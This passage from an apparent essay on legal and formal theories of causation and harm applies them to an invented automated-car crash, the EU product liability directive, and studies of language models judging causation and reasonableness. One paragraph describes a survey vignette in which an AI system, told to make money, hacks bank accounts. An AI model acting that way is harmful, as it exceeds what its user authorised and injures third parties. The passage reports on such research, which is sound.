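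The definitions also give different results for a defence AI companies might offer, that the user could have found the information elsewhere. Suppose the burglar would otherwise have used a printed manual, so the neighbour would have lost her property anyway. Richens and colleagues' basic definition then gives a harm of 0. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows us to hold fixed that he never opened the manual, so the chatbot's answer again counts as a cause of the loss and as a harm.

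Making either definition follow the legal doctrine therefore requires an added rule, perhaps that an act does no harm if another person's free, deliberate and informed act comes between it and the outcome. *Reeves* shows that such a rule needs an exception for defendants who had a duty to prevent the intervening act, so someone would have to decide which kinds of misuse an AI company must guard against. Without the exception, a chatbot that explained the alarm to a user who had just announced the burglary would count as doing no harm. Leaving the rule out fits Beckers and colleagues' view that harm is morally neutral, and it leaves responsibility for a separate inquiry, as Wright proposes. But a system that only minimised harm in this broad sense would have a reason to refuse the homeowner too, because it can't be sure that she isn't a burglar.

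## Where the norms could come from

Beckers and colleagues took the waiter's default from local custom, and Halpern and Hitchcock ranked Anne's and Bob's faults by the criminal law. Neither choice follows from the formal theory, so a modeller who needs a ranking or a default has to get it from elsewhere. The obvious sources are statistics, the law, the product's design and surveys of the public. These sources can disagree even about a single crash.

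### One crash and four standards

The following invented case adapts the one about the driver who hit a child at 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The car is now automated, and traffic on the street averages 38. At 30 the car would have stopped in time. Let S be 1 if the car is doing 38 and 0 if it is doing 30, R be 1 if the child runs out and I be 1 if she is injured:

I = min(S, R)

The car's speed and the child's running out are both but-for conditions. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's clause, the speed is a cause only if its witness (a world where the car does 30 and the child still runs out) is at least as normal as what happened. The child runs out in both worlds, so the comparison depends only on whether 30 is at least as normal a speed as 38.

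Suppose each source gives us one speed, n, as the most normal, and other speeds are less normal the further they are from n. Then the speed is a cause if

|30 − n| ≤ |38 − n|

which holds when n is 34 or less.

| Source of the norm | Most normal speed, n | Is the speed a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 38 | no |
| Law | 30 | yes |
| Proper functioning, if the design keeps to the limit | 30 | yes |
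| Proper functioning, if the design keeps pace with traffic | 38 | no |
| Surveyed opinion | probably between 30 and 38 | only if n is 34 or less |

The survey row relies on Bear and Knobe's finding that people blend the average and the ideal. If people consider 30 ideal and give the average a weight of w, then n = 30 + 8w, and the speed is a cause only if w is at most 1/2.

Children seldom run into the road, so if we rank that event by frequency, the child's running out is a cause in every row of the table. In the rows marked "no", it is the only cause, and the car's speed is a mere condition.

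### Frequency

Traffic counts cost little to collect, and the company being sued can't easily manipulate them. Frequency is also the only one of the four sources that covers events nobody regulates or designs, such as lightning.

But it never counts a common wrong as a cause, which was Stapleton's objection to Hart and Honoré. On our street, a speed of 38 would never be a cause of an injury, however many children the cars hit. American courts rejected this reasoning for negligence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) quotes Judge Learned Hand's remark in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure".

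Judging normality by frequency also requires a comparison group, and traffic counts don't determine which group to use. Other automated cars may all keep to 30, while this particular model always does 38. The speed is then a cause if we compare the car with other automated cars, but not if we compare it with others of the same model.

### Law

The speed limit avoids both problems. It was public before the crash, it applies to every car on the street, and the authorities can change it openly if it is a bad limit.

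A speed limit works so well here because it is a rule. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) explain the legal distinction between rules, which specify in advance what complies, and standards such as reasonable care, which require judgment in each case. Few of an AI system's actions are covered by a rule like a speed limit. For most of them, the law offers only a standard, and a court has to find the norm somewhere else.

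The main new European law on the subject, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains such a standard. It replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and counts software as a product. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. The original wording, which still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, was "after 9 December 2026". That would have left products launched on 9 December outside both laws, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

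Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The word "entitled" makes this mostly a prescriptive norm. A parent on our street may well expect cars to do 38 but still be entitled to expect 30. The test works much like Beckers and colleagues' default utility, since the injured person can complain if the product falls below a certain level of safety. The directive doesn't fix that level, so courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale.

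It also contains presumptions that the defendant may rebut. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the product is defective and the damage is "typically consistent with the defect", the court must presume that the defect caused it. The court must also presume a defect, causation, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

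These presumptions help claimants who lack evidence, but they don't select among known but-for conditions as a normality ranking does. In our case, everybody knows the car would have stopped if it had been doing 30, and the dispute is whether doing 38 was a defect. The presumption of defect may not help with that either, because a speed limit is a rule for road users and a court might not treat it as a safety requirement for products.

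The directive settles one question that Hart and Honoré's second principle left to the courts. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the maker remains fully liable. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce that liability. A maker could still argue that a burglar's free choice meant the defect was not a cause, but it could not use the burglar's share of the blame to reduce its liability.

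The law is an incomplete source of norms because it covers only some harms. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. This list does not include being wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*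 (2025). A European Parliament committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national law, and the norms may differ between countries.

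### Design specifications

A specification can cover details that no statute mentions, such as how quickly the brakes must respond after the sensors detect a child. If the brakes responded late, the delay would count as abnormal under the specification, just as the red wire did under the rule about the battery.

Taking the norm from the design document is a problem because the maker writes it. Two companies could sell cars that behave identically on our street, where one design document specifies a speed of 30 and the other specifies keeping pace with traffic. The speed would be a cause of the injury only in the first case. Any company that knew this would choose the second document.

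Some systems have no specification for the behaviour being judged. If engineers trained the car to imitate human drivers, nobody may ever have written down a speed. The nearest thing to a design standard would be "drive as people do", which gives the same norm as the traffic count, 38.

The directive limits the maker's control by treating the design and the instructions only as circumstances to consider. A court can find a car defective even if it did exactly what its designers intended.

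### Surveys

We could instead ask the public whether the speed caused the injury, but their answers may depend on what they think of whoever is driving, as with Alicke's speeding driver.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, their 50 participants rated the system 80.4 as a cause on average and the user 42.2. Blame ratings were almost the same (78.4 and 45). A second group judged a version in which the user ordered the hacking, and rated the user as more of a cause than the system (82 against 62.2).

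These differences could reflect who chose the illegal means, which seems sensible to consider. Carro and Lagnado then had the system give the instruction and the human do the hacking, with a more worrying result. Participants consistently judged the human to be more causal than an AI system that had done the same thing. A survey about our crash might therefore give different answers for an automated car and a human driver at the same speed.

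We can't easily correct for this bias because its direction varies. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and another in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision on a farm.

A better survey would ask only what speed is normal or reasonable on the street, without mentioning a crash. Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred people questions of this kind about thirteen legal matters, such as how many weeks late a building project may reasonably run. Patel and colleagues report that the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal. This method keeps blame from influencing the answer, but local custom can still influence it. People who live among drivers doing 38 may give a higher figure than people elsewhere, and a court that received only the final number couldn't tell how much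 of it reflected local habit.

### Asking a language model

Language models can answer such questions in seconds, including about cases that no statute or survey covers. Arbel proposes that judges use them as a kind of dictionary for reasonableness, to check their own intuitions against those of ordinary people. Whether this would work for causation depends on how closely the models match people's causal judgments and on which norms they use.

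The early results were poor. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories from experiments on causal judgment and asked 25 people about each. They compared these answers with those of language models, counting each as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% agreement, but answering "no" every time would have scored about 35%. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say "yes" if the event was abnormal. GPT-4, like people, gave more weight to prescriptive norms than to statistical ones, but ChatGPT, from the same company, did the opposite. In our case, giving more weight to prescriptive norms favours 30, and giving more weight to statistical norms favours 38.

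Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, got better results by dividing the task between a language model and a fixed procedure. In their method, HCR-Reasoner, the model lists the events in a story and labels whether each one was an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it violated a norm and whether someone intended it. The procedure then turns the labels into a yes-or-no answer. They tested the method on 141 causal questions from an older benchmark and on a new set of 1,093, most of which GPT-4o wrote by adapting the older stories.

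| Model | Questions | Model alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | older set | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | older set | 54.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | new set | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | new set | 55.0% | 67.2% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On their own they barely beat the 53.8% that a constant "yes" would score. Four people who answered 100 of the new questions averaged 65.75%. The correct answer is whatever most people said, so a person can score low by being in the minority on divisive stories, without having poor judgment. The models in the table date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

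The speed in our crash was necessary for the injury but not sufficient, so HCR-Reasoner would return "yes" if the speed violated a norm or if someone chose it knowing that it could foreseeably cause harm. If we set intention aside, the answer depends on whether the language model classifies driving at 38 as a norm violation when traffic averages 38 and the limit is 30. The procedure has one label for all norms and no instruction for when they conflict. A high score on stories that state one clear norm is little evidence that a model would handle this conflict well.

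Work from 2026 mostly tests related judgments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people assigned responsibility in a healthcare story. When rating responsibility for the behaviour itself on a five-point scale, models averaged 4.43 and people 4.42. On two other questions, reasoning models matched people, while other models gave lower ratings. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), the correlation between models' and people's estimates of causal probabilities reached 0.85, but the tasks did not test the effect of norms.

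In the most relevant new study, Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities to 26 models and 500 people. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's, but varied less and were more favourable to governments and corporations. They were also closer to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and ask for more research. If the same tendency extended to crashes, a model asked for a reasonable speed would tend to give an answer that favoured the car's maker.

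Companies train their models to give answers people approve of, which may also affect the norms the models supply. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models before and after such training on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the earlier versions predicted people's decisions better by nearly ten to one. The later versions did better in one-shot textbook games, where people behave more as theory recommends. So a model with this training, if asked what drivers usually do, might give an answer closer to what they should do. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that further training strengthened every tested model's tendency to call bad side effects more intentional than good ones.

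Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested directly for a shift towards the ideal. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind in 36 categories, and in 24 of them the third answer lay on the ideal side of the average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the spontaneous answers were small numbers and the ideal was often zero, so almost any small number would count as a shift towards it. For a person's daily calories, for example, the model gave 2,400 as the average and 2,000 as the ideal, but its spontaneous answers averaged 3.7. Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. The model could report the average hours accurately from a list, but its spontaneous answer moved towards whatever amount the prompt had described as good.

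Arbel's results suggest the opposite problem. In his simulated negligence cases, models gave more weight to what other people do than to costs and benefits, as human participants had. A model that judged our car this way might excuse it because everyone else was speeding. Arbel also found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and the verdict in our case depends on those weights.

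We also can't treat repeated answers from a model as a survey. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the narrow spread of simulated answers to the training that makes models follow instructions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models can pick the answer most people chose while misestimating how many people chose it. If 55% of a town thinks 38 is normal, a model might report that view and omit the other 45%.

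A language model could still be useful for drafting a ranking that people then check. If it returns only a verdict, nobody can inspect how much frequency, law and opinion each contributed.

### When automated systems change what is usual

So far we have assumed that the traffic stays the same. Now let a share p of the cars on the street be automated and keep to 30, while everyone else does 38. The average speed becomes

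n = 38 − 8p

Once at least half the cars are automated, n is 34 or less, and a speed of 38 counts as a cause under the frequency ranking. A human driver whose driving hasn't changed then counts as a cause of injuries because other people bought automated cars.

The change can also go the other way. Suppose all traffic keeps to 30, and one company's cars make up 60% of it. A software update then raises those cars' speed to 38, and the average rises to 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 30 = 34.8. The update has made the street more dangerous, but it has also made 38 normal, so the frequency ranking no longer counts that speed as a cause. A single human driver could never do this, but a company that controls thousands of identical cars could do it overnight. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers converge on similar answers, so several companies might do it without any agreement.

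Surveyed opinion would follow more slowly. If people give the average speed a weight of three quarters and an ideal of 30 a weight of one quarter, they consider 36 normal when traffic averages 38, so the car's speed isn't a cause. If half the traffic then slows to 30, the average falls to 34 and the speed they consider normal falls to 33. The car's speed becomes a cause, although nobody's ideal has changed. If people also learn what is reasonable from chatbots, later surveys will partly measure the chatbots' answers.

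The speed limit stays at 30 throughout, unless legislators raise it to match the traffic. A legal standard based on what people are entitled to expect is less stable, because it may rise as automated cars get safer. The European Union's directive partly limits this by requiring courts to consider when the product reached the market or, if the maker kept control of it afterwards, when that control ended. Under the directive, a product also doesn't become defective merely because a better one has appeared. A modeller who ranks worlds by frequency could likewise fix a date for the traffic count, but would then have to justify it.
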